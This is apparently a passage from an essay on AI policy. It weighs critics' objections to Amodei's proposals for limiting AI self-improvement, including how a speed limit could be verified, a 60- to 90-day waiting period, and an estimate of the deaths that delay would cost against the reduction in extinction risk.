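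The New Indian Express columnist comes closest to meeting the new burden, but objects to only one measure. Amodei had pointed to the American and Soviet limits on missiles as a model for limiting how fast AI improves itself. The columnist replies that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because nobody could reliably detect them from a distance. Unless someone invents a way to measure AI's self-improvement, only honest parties would keep to a limit on it.

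This version of the useless-measure claim is strong against an agreement with China but weaker against a rule inside one country, where evaluators working in the companies could check how those companies use their models. The 60- to 90-day waiting period Amodei proposed in November is easier to check than a general speed limit.

The waiting period is specific enough that both sides can argue about it with numbers. If all of AI's benefits came five months later, the longest delay in Lifland's estimate, and AI would avert a tenth of deaths, the delay would lead to about 2.6 million more deaths. To prevent as many expected deaths, the rule would have to cut the risk of extinction by 0.03 percentage points, which is less than a hundredth of a 5 percent risk. A critic who accepts that risk can still object that AI would avert far more than a tenth of deaths, or that researchers would learn almost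 nothing in five extra months.

The second objection should worry Amodei more, because people who fear AI more than he does partly agree with it. Lifland doubts that a year or two of research would be enough, and Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his optimism without arguing for it. Amodei's critics in the White House have not pressed him on this, and someone who calls the danger a hoax would find it hard to do so.
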